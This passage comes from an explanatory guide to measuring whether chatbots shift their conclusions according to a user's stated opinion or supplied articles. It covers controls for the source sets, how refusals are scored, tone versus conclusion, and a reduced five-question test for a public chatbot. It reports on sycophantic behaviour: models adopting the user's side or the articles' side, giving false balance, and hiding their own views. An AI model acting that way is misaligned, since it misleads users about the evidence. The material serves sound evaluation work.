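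To prevent this, the tester can match the two sets for length, type of source and strength of evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses equally plausible conflicting claims to test the effect of the source alone. The documents should also be equally explicit about the question they address. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier research in which pages with explicit claims of relevance were more convincing to models, regardless of the pages' citations or the quality of their information.

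**The grader scores refusals as neutral.** If A refused 12 of the 40 questions in each condition and averaged -0.7 and +0.7 on the other 28, scoring the refusals as 0 would lower its evidence responsiveness from 0.7 to 0.49. The tester should compare only questions that the system answered in both conditions. Yang and colleagues also checked whether their conclusions held if they counted every refusal as supporting, opposing or neutral.

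The user's view might change C's tone but not its conclusion. For example, C might praise a supporter's concern for students and still reach the same verdict on free tuition. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which tests how models interpret data, the grader records a changed conclusion separately from a change in tone alone. Grading C's answers the same way would show whether its score of 0.6 reflects different arguments or just friendlier wording.

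### A reduced test for a public chatbot

Someone with only a public chatbot can do a smaller version with five questions, three open and two settled.

1. Turn off the chatbot's memory, if possible, and start a new chat for every question.
2. Ask each question without giving an opinion, then as a supporter, then as an opponent.
3. Ask again without an opinion, but paste in three articles that all support one side. Repeat this with three similar articles for the other side. Tell the chatbot to use the articles and not to search, and check that it shows no other sources.
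4. Do everything twice, which takes 50 chats in all.
5. Score each answer as +1, 0 or -1, and count the specific arguments it gives.

If the chatbot repeatedly argues for whichever side the articles take, documents can determine its stance on that question. A chatbot that says there are good arguments on both sides of whether vaccines cause autism is giving false balance.

But five questions are far too few for a general score. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would extend about 0.62 on either side, so even A's result of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value of 0.1. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

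The reduced test also can't establish that sources caused an ordinary answer. It shows what the chatbot can do with pasted articles, but not how it used the pages it found earlier. Models may also use pasted articles differently from search results. When Xiao and Yu had ten models search for answers, nine were clearly more likely, by 8 to 66 percentage points, to adopt a wrong answer if a document supporting it came first. When the models received all the evidence in full, the researchers detected an effect of order in only one.

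With search on, the reduced test also can't separate the effect of the user's opinion from that of the pages the chatbot retrieved.

Consistently balanced answers don't prove that preference training taught the chatbot to hedge, because a hidden instruction or knowledge of both sides could also produce them. They also don't prove that the model has no preference. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, when the user presented the question as a hypothetical, 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position didn't mention that the model had its own view.
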